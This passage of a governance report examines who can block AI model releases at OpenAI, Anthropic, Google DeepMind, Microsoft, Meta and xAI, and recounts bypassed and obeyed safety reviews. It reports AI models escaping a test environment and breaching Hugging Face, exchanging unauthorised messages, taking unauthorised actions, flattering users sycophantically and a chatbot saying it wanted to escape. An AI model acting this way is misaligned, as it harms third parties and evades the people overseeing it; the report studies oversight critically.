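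The agreements gave OpenAI until late October 2026 to have a second director who sits only on the nonprofit's board, and Not For Private Gain criticized it for not having named one. In September, after that criticism, the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the SSC. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later worked on testing advanced models for the US government. He attends the company's board only as a non-voting observer, so his appointment appears to meet the requirement.

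A company that wanted a compliant committee probably would not have chosen Christiano. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he did not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He added that people should judge OpenAI by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify. His appointment gives the SSC a second member with technical expertise and no seat on the company's board. Any members other than Kolter and Christiano still sit on both boards.

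The committee's lack of staff may be a bigger problem than its membership. All of its members are part-time; Christiano, for example, also has a government post, in which he will recuse himself from OpenAI matters and all model evaluations. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to support its oversight of the company, although the nonprofit has hired people to make grants. The agreements require the company to provide the nonprofit with staff and resources at no cost. That contract is not public either, and staff on loan from the company would have to investigate their own employer.

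Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in the same trial that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization". Not For Private Gain takes this as a sign that OpenAI's leaders don't think of the nonprofit as an overseer. But Taylor was answering a question about staff for safety research, so he may not have been describing the SSC's role.

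The SSC has no investigators of its own, so it depends largely on what management tells it. Under the Preparedness Framework, it can review decisions and require reports from leadership, but those reports come from the people whose decisions it is reviewing. Those people may not know the answers either. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible, so even honest managers could not have told the committee before then. One OpenAI team had noticed models exchanging messages without permission as early as May. Nobody outside the company knows whether the SSC heard about it. OpenAI says the committee is overseeing the investigation.

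### The framework with legal force

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second safety framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice. California can penalise the company for failing to follow this framework. OpenAI (2026) still calls the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, and that framework includes practices that go beyond what the law requires.

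The newer framework bars OpenAI from deploying a model whose remaining risk is above an acceptable level, unless it adds protections that reduce the risk enough. OpenAI also has to record why it considers the risk acceptable and what could make that reasoning invalid. However, deciding whether a model has reached a dangerous level is a "holistic judgment", and the details of how OpenAI makes deployment decisions are in the appendix of the Preparedness Framework that lets the chief executive overrule the SAG. The law therefore strengthens the release rule without changing who applies it. A regulator would have an easy case if OpenAI released a model it had recorded as too dangerous, but a harder one if the chief executive had rejected the SAG's advice and recorded the risk as acceptable. In that case, the SAG's written recommendation would be useful evidence.

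Not For Private Gain calls the newer Frontier Governance Framework "watered-down". It points out that the framework does not require OpenAI to stop developing a Critical model, does not make the SAG responsible for judging thresholds and safeguards, and applies mainly to models that OpenAI has released externally. It also criticises the new wording that OpenAI "may" consult outside experts. That change is smaller than it looks, because the Preparedness Framework promised outside testing only where OpenAI thought it was warranted and feasible.

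In other respects the newer framework covers more. It applies to a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, a far lower threshold than the Preparedness Framework's thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars. It also includes harmful manipulation, such as election interference, whereas OpenAI dropped persuasion from the Preparedness Framework in 2025. But OpenAI expects to deal with manipulation mostly by monitoring models after release, so this category is unlikely to delay a launch.

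The two frameworks also differ in how OpenAI can change them. The SAG recommends changes to the Preparedness Framework, and leadership decides. OpenAI has to present material changes to the Frontier Governance Framework to the SSC "for oversight" and publish them, with its reasons, within 30 days. These requirements make it harder to weaken a rule quietly before a launch. They don't clearly require the committee's consent, though, and 30 days is long enough for OpenAI to change a rule and release a model under it before the public finds out.

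## Who can stop a release at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other companies

At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who runs the company's safety framework, decides jointly with the chief executive whether the risks of its models are acceptable. OpenAI's reviewers, by contrast, only advise the chief executive. Anthropic's board of directors usually hears about the decision afterwards, as does the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders that elects most of the board. Anthropic set out these rules in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8.

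### Risk Reports and the executives who approve them

Anthropic's main safety document is the Risk Report, which assesses the dangers of all its public models and some internal ones. Experts inside the company draft it and collect criticism from colleagues and usually from trusted outsiders. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then review the draft and the criticism, and make "the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any plans that depend on it. Once they have approved the report, they promptly send it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, together with their decisions and the internal feedback. Directors can therefore see which objections the executives rejected, but only after the decision.

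Anthropic's board and the Trust must approve the report themselves when "marginal risk analysis" plays a major role in the decision to release a model. This is the argument that a model adds little danger because other companies' models already pose much of the same risk. For example, suppose a new model could help someone make a biological weapon, but two rival models on the market could do so as well. Anthropic would need the directors' and trustees' approval if it decided to release the model largely because doing so would barely change the danger.

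If Anthropic considers the industry's overall risk high and relies only "partly" on comparison with rivals, it has to publish extra analysis, but the two executives can still approve the report alone, without that consent. Anthropic gives no test for when the comparison's role goes from partial to major. Executives who want to avoid a vote therefore have a reason to argue that the model is safe in absolute terms, even when the comparison with rivals is the more honest argument.

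### What decides an individual launch

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, and each covers the company's models as of a date up to 30 days before publication. If Anthropic released a model the day after that date, up to seven months could pass before a Risk Report had to cover it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) came out in August, and the company did not have to publish a new one before launching Claude Mythos 5.1 in September or Claude Mythos 5.2 in November.

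Separating the Risk Report from the release means staff don't have to rush the report to meet a launch date. Anthropic says the 30-day gap similarly spares staff from adding last-minute developments. The drawback is that an unfinished Risk Report doesn't hold up a release.

The only one of the officer's duties that applies to a single launch is "approving relevant model development or deployment decisions" on the basis of the company's risk assessments. Read plainly, this requires the officer's approval, so a launch should wait while the officer is undecided. But Anthropic doesn't define "relevant" or set a minimum time for the officer's review. It also has no published rule for what happens if the officer refuses and the chief executive wants to go ahead.

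When Anthropic releases a model that is significantly more capable than every model it has already analysed in public, it must publish an analysis of the new model's risks. The launch team therefore has to finish the analysis by launch day. If an internal model poses significantly greater risks than the models already analysed, Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of recognising this. Neither rule requires anyone outside management to approve the analysis.

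### The Responsible Scaling Officer

The policy describes the officer only as "a designated member of staff". In October 2024 Anthropic appointed Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, to replace Sam McCandlish, another co-founder. Kaplan therefore had to approve models from research he helped to lead. A co-founder can refuse a chief executive more easily than most employees can, because he is harder to dismiss and doesn't need the job. But he also owns a large stake in the company, and by the earlier formula, shares make a reviewer too willing to launch.

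The officer also proposes changes to the policy, settles questions about what it means, checks major contracts against it, makes sure the work has enough resources and receives reports of possible breaches. The same person helps write the rules, interprets them and approves decisions under them. An accountant would want to divide these powers, but combining them gives the officer more influence than a reviewer who can only comment. As checks, staff can report a breach to someone else, and about once a year an outside firm reviews whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, though not whether its decisions were right.

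Anthropic's board has to approve any change to the policy, after consulting the Trust, and the company must publish the new version by the day it takes effect. This is stricter than OpenAI's rule, which lets leadership change the Preparedness Framework on its own authority. Even so, Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February 24 and July 8, 2026, and twice in that time revised its definition of the threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI research.

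### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic created the Trust so that people with no financial interest in the company would choose most of its directors. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the trustees have expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. They hold a special class of stock that pays nothing but lets them elect and remove a majority of the board.

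The Trust's power to replace directors gives it strong influence over the company but little over any particular release. Trustees who objected to a launch would normally have to persuade the directors to intervene, or replace them with directors who would. They could hardly do that in the few days before a launch, and under the usual procedure they might not learn of the decision in time. An April 2026 revision of the policy gave the Trust regular briefings, the right to request an outside review of a Risk Report and a veto over who conducts it, but no general power to stop a model's release.

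Anthropic's founders keep a good deal of control. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single share with 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally, including the election of the directors whom the Trust doesn't choose. Chief executive Dario Amodei sits on the board, and his sister Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, chairs it. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger who follows the AI companies, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. He also thinks the Trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

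The law gives Anthropic's directors more freedom than an ordinary company's directors have, but doesn't require them to put safety first. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI. A director could cite that balance to defend a vote for either a costly delay or the launch. OpenAI's directors, by contrast, must disregard stockholders' interests on safety and security issues. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) quotes Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, as saying that the "real test" will come when the public benefit becomes costly.

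Mowshowitz found little in the October filing to suggest that Anthropic would delay. In his reading, Anthropic would admit outside evaluators even if its rivals did not, but would otherwise slow development only if the whole industry did, and it played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He also reports that Anthropic told investors it would lose to its rivals unless it could use AI to build better AI. Companies write such filings to warn investors about risks to their money, so the filing is weak evidence of what Anthropic would do in an emergency. Anthropic did announce a delay within five weeks.

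### The pause commitment that Anthropic removed

Until February 2026, Anthropic's officer could cite a rule when objecting to a dangerous launch. The *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) called the policy a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk below acceptable levels.

Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, removed that commitment. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It promises, for example, to maintain its existing protections against people who want help with chemical and biological weapons. Stronger measures, such as security that could stop a well-resourced government from stealing a model, became recommendations for the industry. Anthropic clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever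 it thinks that is appropriate. An officer can still stop a launch, but only by persuading the chief executive that stopping is wise. Before version 3.0, it was enough to show that the safeguards were missing.

The old commitment was weaker than it sounded because it had an escape clause. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research group GovAI, traces the clause through the earlier versions. In 2023 Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless competitor close to causing a global catastrophe. The second version broadened this to any developer that had passed one of Anthropic's danger thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. The clause was in a footnote, and Williams and Freund write that Anthropic failed to correct the many readers who took the commitment to be unconditional.

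OpenAI's framework still has a clause like this. Anthropic now starts from a lower requirement and promises to raise it in certain circumstances.

### Whether one company's pause makes the world safer

Anthropic defends the change by arguing that the danger to society comes from all the companies together. It argues that if one company stops to build safeguards while the others continue, the companies with the weakest protections set the pace, and the one that stopped loses its ability to do safety research on the best models. Semafor quotes an executive as saying that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", and a board member who preferred flexible responses to "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

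A little algebra separates the claims in this argument. Let a be the risk from Anthropic's own models, which a pause would remove, and d the extra risk from rivals if Anthropic dropped back. Let g be the reduction in rivals' risk if a pause alarmed governments or competitors into acting. A pause lowers the total risk when

a + g > d

Suppose a pause by Anthropic cuts the risk from its own models by 1 percentage point but raises the risk from rivals by 2 points. If no new rules follow, the total risk rises by 1 point, as Anthropic fears. If the pause leads to rules that cut rivals' risk by 1.5 points, the total falls by half a point. Nobody has measured any of these quantities, and Anthropic has a financial reason to believe that a pause would add a lot of risk from rivals and that new rules would remove little of it, because a pause would cost it revenue.

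Williams and Freund argue that a pause would have been a credible signal that Anthropic took the danger seriously, and could have galvanised others to address the collective problem. They doubt that a Risk Report admitting to unacceptable risk while justifying a launch would have the same effect. They also worry that other companies will copy Anthropic's weaker commitment but not its new reports. If the problem is that companies can't stop alone, they argue, Anthropic should have been pushing harder for regulation that would stop them all.

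They still came to view the change more favourably than they had at first. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and it is better for a company to withdraw a promise it doesn't intend to keep and explain why. The old rule also gave the company an incentive to deny that a model had crossed a threshold, since admitting it could trigger very expensive safeguards or a halt. This is a strong point, because the evaluation team would feel that pressure first. Milder consequences make it easier to report a crossed threshold honestly, but they also protect the public less once the company has reported it.

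Williams and Freund suggest a middle course, requiring board approval to release any model above a certain level of capability. This would take the hardest launch decisions away from Anthropic's executives, with few drawbacks, and wouldn't oblige the company to stop while its rivals continued.

### When Anthropic still promises to delay

Anthropic has committed to delay in two cases, both of which depend on its competitors. In the first, it has built or is about to build a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It would then delay development and release until it could make a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead. In the second, there is strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is close to having one, has strong safety measures. Anthropic would then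 delay until its own measures matched theirs.

A model counts as highly capable if it crosses the policy's threshold for automating AI research. It can do so if AI capabilities improve, or the company expects them to improve, at twice the earlier rate, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research. On November 10, 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met this threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that it based this judgment on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. Zinner points out that this is compatible with the system card for Mythos 5.2, which had concluded a day earlier, with some uncertainty, that this particular model did not meet the threshold.

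Under the policy, meeting the threshold calls for ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of AI development, systematic tests of the models' behaviour and outside review of Risk Reports, but it doesn't by itself stop a release. The commitment to delay while in the lead is unlikely to apply, because Amodei wrote that month that the leading American companies "are rarely more than a few months apart". The other commitment doesn't apply if even one competitor is careless.

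### The delay of November 2026

Anthropic has slowed down even when no rule forced it to. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents in July, one of which involved unauthorised actions by Claude Mythos 5. On November 30 Amodei announced a longer delay, of at least six weeks, to the first stage of training the company's next model. The delay was mainly meant to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as its developers intend.

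Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no security incident prompted Anthropic's decision to delay training. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models.

These delays weaken the claim that a company can't afford to slow down alone. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. One morning's trading doesn't show what a six-week delay will cost, and a short delay is much cheaper than an open-ended pause, which Amodei still rejects. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls stopping AI development "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might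 then build powerful AI first, and asks for laws that would slow every American company.

The November measures also rely on management's judgement of Anthropic's own work. Nolan reports that the company could extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. It has moved dozens of technical staff from building models to safety and security work and is moving more than 100 others, which gives reviewers more help but doesn't increase their authority.

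In a trial, Anthropic will wait at least 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to make later models more capable. This would give staff two weeks to examine the model without having to argue for the time. But as Lotz describes the trial, the wait applies to research inside the company and not to sales, so it wouldn't guarantee time for a review before a public launch.

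### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm without further protection. Under the versions published in 2025, when a model reaches one, staff prepare a safety case, a written argument that the safeguards are sufficient. Google makes the model generally available only after a corporate governance body judges the safety case adequate. On paper, this approval requirement is firmer than OpenAI's advisory review.

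The people who approve releases are still company leaders. In the February 2025 version of its safety framework, Google DeepMind named three councils that might review its response to a dangerous model, but it did not specify which council would handle which case. Shane Legg, a co-founder, led the AGI Safety Council, and the company's chief operating officer co-chaired the Responsibility and Safety Council. They are senior enough to stop a launch, but they also have their own reasons to want it to go ahead. Google also warned in that version that whether it adopted the framework's measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Anthropic rewrote its own policy a year later on much the same reasoning.

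### Microsoft, Meta and xAI

Under Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* of February 2025, staff write a recommendation, which must show that safeguards have reduced the model's risk to low or medium and that the benefits outweigh the remaining risk. The executive officers responsible for Microsoft's AI governance programme, or their delegates, decide whether to approve it. They must also judge whether staff made a good-faith attempt to find the model's full abilities, so a rushed test could be a reason to refuse. Microsoft promised to pause development and deployment if it found a risk it couldn't sufficiently reduce. The framework doesn't specify who the approvers are or whom they answer to, so it's unclear how independent they are.

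Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, also from February 2025, sets simple rules for risky models but doesn't make clear who decides when they apply. Meta would stop developing a model whose risk was "critical" and would not release one whose risk was "high" until it had reduced the risk to "moderate". Experts inside and outside the company contribute to the assessment, and senior decision-makers, whom Meta didn't name, review it. The thresholds also depend on whether a model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe, so rating the risk involves comparing the model with existing tools. At Anthropic, relying heavily on that kind of comparison triggers a vote of the board and the Trust.

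xAI relied more on numbers. In its *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025, it would deploy a model only if the model answered fewer than one in 20 of a set of restricted questions, and if it lied in less than half of the cases on a test of honesty. A launch team would find it hard to talk its way past a failed score. But the honesty limit would admit a model that lied 49% of the time, and xAI could change the test. The company assigned "risk owners" to particular dangers without saying who made the final decision to release.

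Leading Chinese companies had published less by the end of 2025, and DeepSeek had no comparable framework. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute that trains its own models, published one in July 2025 with the safety organisation Concordia AI. The framework sorts models into a green zone for routine deployment, a yellow zone for controlled deployment with stronger safeguards, and a red zone in which development or deployment should stop.

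### The decision rules compared

Companies revise these documents often, so the table gives the date of each set of rules.

| Company and date of rules | Who recommends | Who decides | Can the reviewer block a release? | Whom the reviewer answers to | What the rules leave undisclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or delegate | The group can't; a committee of nonprofit directors can | Leadership appoints the group | The exact terms of the directors' power |
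| Anthropic, July 2026 | Internal experts | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The officer must approve "relevant" launches | Not stated | What happens if the two disagree |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Staff who write the safety case | A corporate governance body | Yes, for models at a critical capability level | Company leaders run the councils | Which council decides which case |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Staff who write the recommendation | Executive officers for AI governance, or delegates | Yes, by refusing approval | Not stated | Who the officers and delegates are |
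| Meta, February 2025 | Internal and outside experts | Senior decision-makers | Not stated | Not stated | Who the decision-makers are |
| xAI, August 2025 | Not stated | Not stated | A failed test score should block it | Not stated | Who applies the limits and can change them |

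## Releases where safety review was bypassed, overruled or obeyed

OpenAI has launched a model despite its testers' doubts, and has cancelled another because it did badly on safety tests. In most publicly known delays, management decided to delay before the company had promised customers a firm date. Most of the evidence concerns OpenAI, because Elon Musk's lawsuit against its chief executive, Sam Altman, put current and former insiders under oath in 2026. Companies announce their delays, which make them look careful, but bypassed reviews usually become known through witnesses and leaks. The number of known cases of each kind is therefore a poor guide to how often each happens.

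### The Deployment Safety Board and the test in India

Microsoft has invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and builds products on its models. In 2021 the two companies set up a review process under a joint Deployment Safety Board. According to Microsoft's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023), they agreed on capability levels at which a model needed review before its first release or later use in products. GPT-4 went through this process. Both companies wanted to sell the models, so the board was not independent of launch pressure, but a product team still had to convince people outside the team.

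In 2022 Microsoft was preparing to add a chatbot to its search engine, Bing. It tested an early version of GPT-4 on a small number of users in India before the board had approved the trial. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of the journalist Keach Hagey's reporting, adds that Altman did not tell OpenAI's directors about the trial.

Microsoft's account of the trial changed. In February 2023 it told Semafor that it had begun testing a chat feature in India in late 2020 with "earlier models". In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 there without the board's approval. Microsoft first denied this, then confirmed that a small trial had included an early version of what became GPT-4 and that the board had not reviewed it beforehand. That admission is the best evidence in the case because it went against Microsoft's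 interest. What Altman knew at the time is less certain.

Microsoft launched the Bing chatbot to a limited set of users in February 2023. Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI* relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had warned Microsoft about the risks of building it on an unreleased version of GPT-4. Within days the chatbot told a New York Times columnist that it loved him and wanted to escape the search engine. Users in India appear to have seen its strange behaviour months earlier, according to Fortune (2023). If the board had been asked to approve the Indian trial, it could have demanded the results before the wider launch.

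The approval requirement failed because Microsoft already had the model (custody, in accounting terms), so its staff could start the trial without authorisation. A bank prevents this by refusing to pay a cheque that lacks a required second signature. The equivalent for a model would be a technical lock that only the reviewer can open.

According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Altman told OpenAI's directors in the winter of 2022 that the safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, a director at the time, later learned that it had approved only one.

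### Murati's sworn account

Mira Murati was OpenAI's chief technology officer when it was preparing GPT-4 Turbo, a faster and cheaper version of GPT-4 that it presented on November 6, 2023, at a developer conference it had announced in advance. In testimony that the jury saw in May 2026, she said Altman had told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the Deployment Safety Board. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026) reports that she answered "no" when a lawyer asked whether she believed Altman had been telling the truth. In 2025, Hagey had identified the model as GPT-4 Turbo.

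According to TokenFeed, a small AI news site, Murati checked Altman's claim with Jason Kwon, then OpenAI's general counsel, and made sure that the model went to the board anyway. The site is a weak source, but Hagey also reported that Kwon had given no such clearance. If this account is right, the review took place only because Murati distrusted what Altman had told her and was senior enough to ask the company's top lawyer. A junior employee told the same thing would probably have let the launch go ahead without the review.

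Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, contended that Altman released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others that it needed none, according to Piedmont Exedra, a local news site that covered the trial. Molo put this to David Schizer, an expert on nonprofit governance, who replied that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. But Schizer was assuming that Molo's facts were true, and Musk's side was paying him $1,500 an hour. According to Murati, Altman made the false statement, but the model did not skip the review.

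Altman took the stand on May 12 and called himself an "honest and trustworthy businessperson" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). This general defence of his character leaves open whether he misled Murati, misunderstood the lawyers or remembers the exchange differently.

Murati now runs a competing AI company, which gives her a motive to damage OpenAI. But she testified that she had wanted Altman to stay as chief executive in 2023, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026), and she had pressed the directors who dismissed him to justify the decision more fully. Her evidence is strong on what Altman told her and weaker on whether he knew it was false. The jury sided with Altman, and Musk plans to appeal, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's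 Altman over Elon Musk* (2026). The verdict doesn't show who was right about the safety review, because the jurors were deciding Musk's claims about OpenAI's change from a nonprofit to a business.

Other witnesses described directors who couldn't rely on what management told them. Tasha McCauley, a director until November 2023, said in a video deposition that the board had "real doubts" about trusting Altman. Shivon Zilis, another former director, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about the release of ChatGPT "without any semblance of board communication", which would have left directors little chance to stop it. Zilis isn't a neutral witness, because she works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him.

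### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also fuelled people's anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. A week later, OpenAI described what had gone wrong in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

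The automated tests had looked good before the launch. OpenAI had also run an A/B test, giving some users the new version while others kept the old one, and those with the new version seemed to like it. But some of the expert testers who talk to each model before release said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Their concerns were mostly about tone and style, and none of them specifically flagged sycophancy. Staff had discussed sycophancy as a risk, but OpenAI's launch checks did not include a test for it.

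OpenAI therefore had to weigh favourable numbers against a vague objection, and it decided to launch. It has not named the people who made that decision. By Sunday, April 27, staff could see that the model was misbehaving, and on Monday they began to restore the previous version. OpenAI later described the launch as "the wrong call".

People enjoy flattery, so A/B tests that measure whether users like a model tend to favor a sycophantic one. OpenAI had also started training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT, which it believed had contributed to the sycophancy. The expert testers were the main check that didn't depend on users' approval, but they could only advise.

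OpenAI then promised to treat deception, unreliability and other behaviour problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was a tester's judgement and the A/B test looked good. It also promised to explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch. The new rule makes it easier for testers to object without quantitative evidence, but OpenAI did not give any tester a veto, and whoever approves the behaviour can still reject an objection as too vague.

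This is one of the better-documented cases because OpenAI admitted its mistake in detail. But the company chose which details to publish, and it didn't include whether anyone argued for waiting or how much the release schedule mattered.

### The decisions before the Hugging Face breach

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was internally testing the hacking abilities of unreleased models, and staff twice went ahead after a warning. On June 27, employees responding to suspicious activity traced it to one of these tests but advised that stopping the test "was not required". On July 4, the models crashed an internal server. OpenAI repaired it and resumed the tests on July 7. By July 16, Hugging Face had publicly disclosed an attack on its systems, which OpenAI later found its own models had carried out.

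Not For Private Gain takes these dates from OpenAI's reports and argues that the breach was foreseeable and avoidable. One employee had admitted that "related incidents have been happening for a while". OpenAI also acknowledged that the monitors it uses to read models' written reasoning "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". The staff who let the tests continue therefore lacked a source of information that might have changed their minds.

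The decisions may have looked more reasonable at the time than they do in hindsight. Staff expect strange activity when they test a model's ability to hack, and they would learn very little if they stopped every test at the first surprise. The July decision is harder to defend, because by then the models had damaged OpenAI's own systems. Three days, including a public holiday and a Sunday, was also little time to find out why.

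OpenAI hasn't said who approved the restart, or whether it consulted the Safety Advisory Group, which reviews models for the chief executive, or the board's Safety and Security Committee. There is also no evidence that a launch date caused the hurry. The models were not on sale, and employees may just have wanted their results. But if the 30-minute rule that OpenAI described in August had been in force on June 27, and the activity had seemed a likely breach of a critical boundary, the company would have expected staff to pause the test unless they could show that it was a false alarm.

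### Who decided to delay

OpenAI has also held models back. The table covers its best-known delays and other circumstances that might explain them.

| Delay | Who decided | Had OpenAI announced a date? | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two unnamed models, before May 2026 | The Safety and Security Committee requested it | Unknown | Unknown |
| Open-weight model, July 2025 | Altman announced it | Only "later this summer" | A rival's new model; a wish to improve the product |
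| GPT-6 Astra, August 2026 | Management announced it | No | The Hugging Face breach, government review, staff departures |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | OpenAI hasn't said | No | A recent model already on sale; bad publicity |

The first row is the only one in which people outside management are known to have asked for the delay. Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, testified about its two formal requests but did not identify the models, the risks or the length of either delay. His sworn testimony is good evidence that the delays happened, but much weaker evidence that the committee can stop a launch that management badly wants, because he also said that nobody had pushed back. Management may have agreed because it respects the committee, or because the committee asked for only a few days and the wait did the company little harm.

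The delays to other models while the committee asked for more data may show more about how it works. Those launches were held because the committee hadn't finished its review, and nobody had to vote against them or declare the models dangerous. This is the advantage of an approval requirement over a veto. The committee's "effective approval right" is a term of the October 2025 agreement with the California Attorney General (2025), and some of the delays may predate it.

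### The open-weight model of July 2025

Altman moved the release of OpenAI's open-weight model from June 2025 to later in the summer because researchers had made an unexpected advance. On July 11, with the release planned for mid-July, he announced a second delay for more safety tests and a review of high-risk areas. "Once weights are out, they can't be pulled back," he wrote. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it on their own computers and train it further, including to remove its safeguards.

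The extra time allowed more of the slow testing that short schedules leave out. OpenAI researchers trained the model further to make it as dangerous as they could in biology and hacking, and reported that it still fell short of the company's "High" threshold. That April, the Financial Times had reported that OpenAI had run such tests only on older, less capable models. The Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results, and OpenAI released the model on August 5, about three weeks late.

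No public evidence shows that the evaluation team forced the delay, though it may well have asked for one. The reason could also have been commercial. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2, a strong open-weight model, on the same day as Altman's announcement, and an OpenAI model that looked weak beside it would have been embarrassing. But OpenAI published the tests it had said it needed time for, which makes the safety explanation more believable. Altman had publicly promised only a release season, so he could add three weeks without missing an announced date.

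### The August 2026 pause on Astra

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would slow development of GPT-6 Astra, for which it had not set a public date. The company told Axios that its evaluators "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*). OpenAI would expand its tests and pause internal work that didn't meet stricter security rules. It did not confirm that the model was Critical until September 1, so it had acted while the result was still uncertain, whereas uncertainty about GPT-4o had counted in favour of launching.

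After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI halted some training for two weeks, including some for Astra, then resumed smaller projects under tighter controls. It held back the larger training runs for future versions of Astra until it had set higher standards for them, and restarted the largest on August 28. Some smaller experiments were still on hold on September 1, when OpenAI described these steps. It released Astra on September 3.

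Management announced the pause, and Altman defended it. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* quotes him as writing that OpenAI had always said it would act if capabilities were "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment". He also told a journalist that the company's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment". OpenAI's safety framework required stronger protections for a Critical model, so the evaluators had a rule to cite. It is not public whether the Safety Advisory Group or the directors' committee recommended the pause.

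The recent breach is the most obvious other explanation. OpenAI had learned that its own models could break into another company, and a second incident would have hurt it far more than a few weeks' delay. The government was also paying attention. That same week, officials had briefed companies on a process for testing models before release, and a White House official said that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the administration of its plans. Several senior safety staff had recently left, and Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued that more researchers would have followed without a pause. He still considered the pause a legitimate effort to avoid releasing a misaligned model. These motives are compatible, and each gave OpenAI a reason to delay.

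OpenAI's published test results compare Astra with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, so they don't show how much the pause itself achieved. In a test that used jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed hacking requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a test based on the breach, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of attempts when its usual safeguards were off, and Astra never did. To measure the effect of the pause, OpenAI would have to publish the same results for Astra from before and after it.

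Anthropic faced a similar choice that month and made the opposite decision. Its models had also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests, after a configuration error gave them internet access. Not For Private Gain attributes the error to an outside vendor. In a 186-page report, Anthropic concluded that its most capable models did not require a pause as long as it followed the safeguards set out there. OpenAI's case was more serious because its models had broken out of a closed environment, so the two decisions could both be right. But in each case the company's own executives judged whether its safeguards were good enough.

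### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, in October 2026. The company expected the model to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, particularly at completing tasks without human help. On September 28, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had abandoned the release, and the company confirmed it the same day. Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety.

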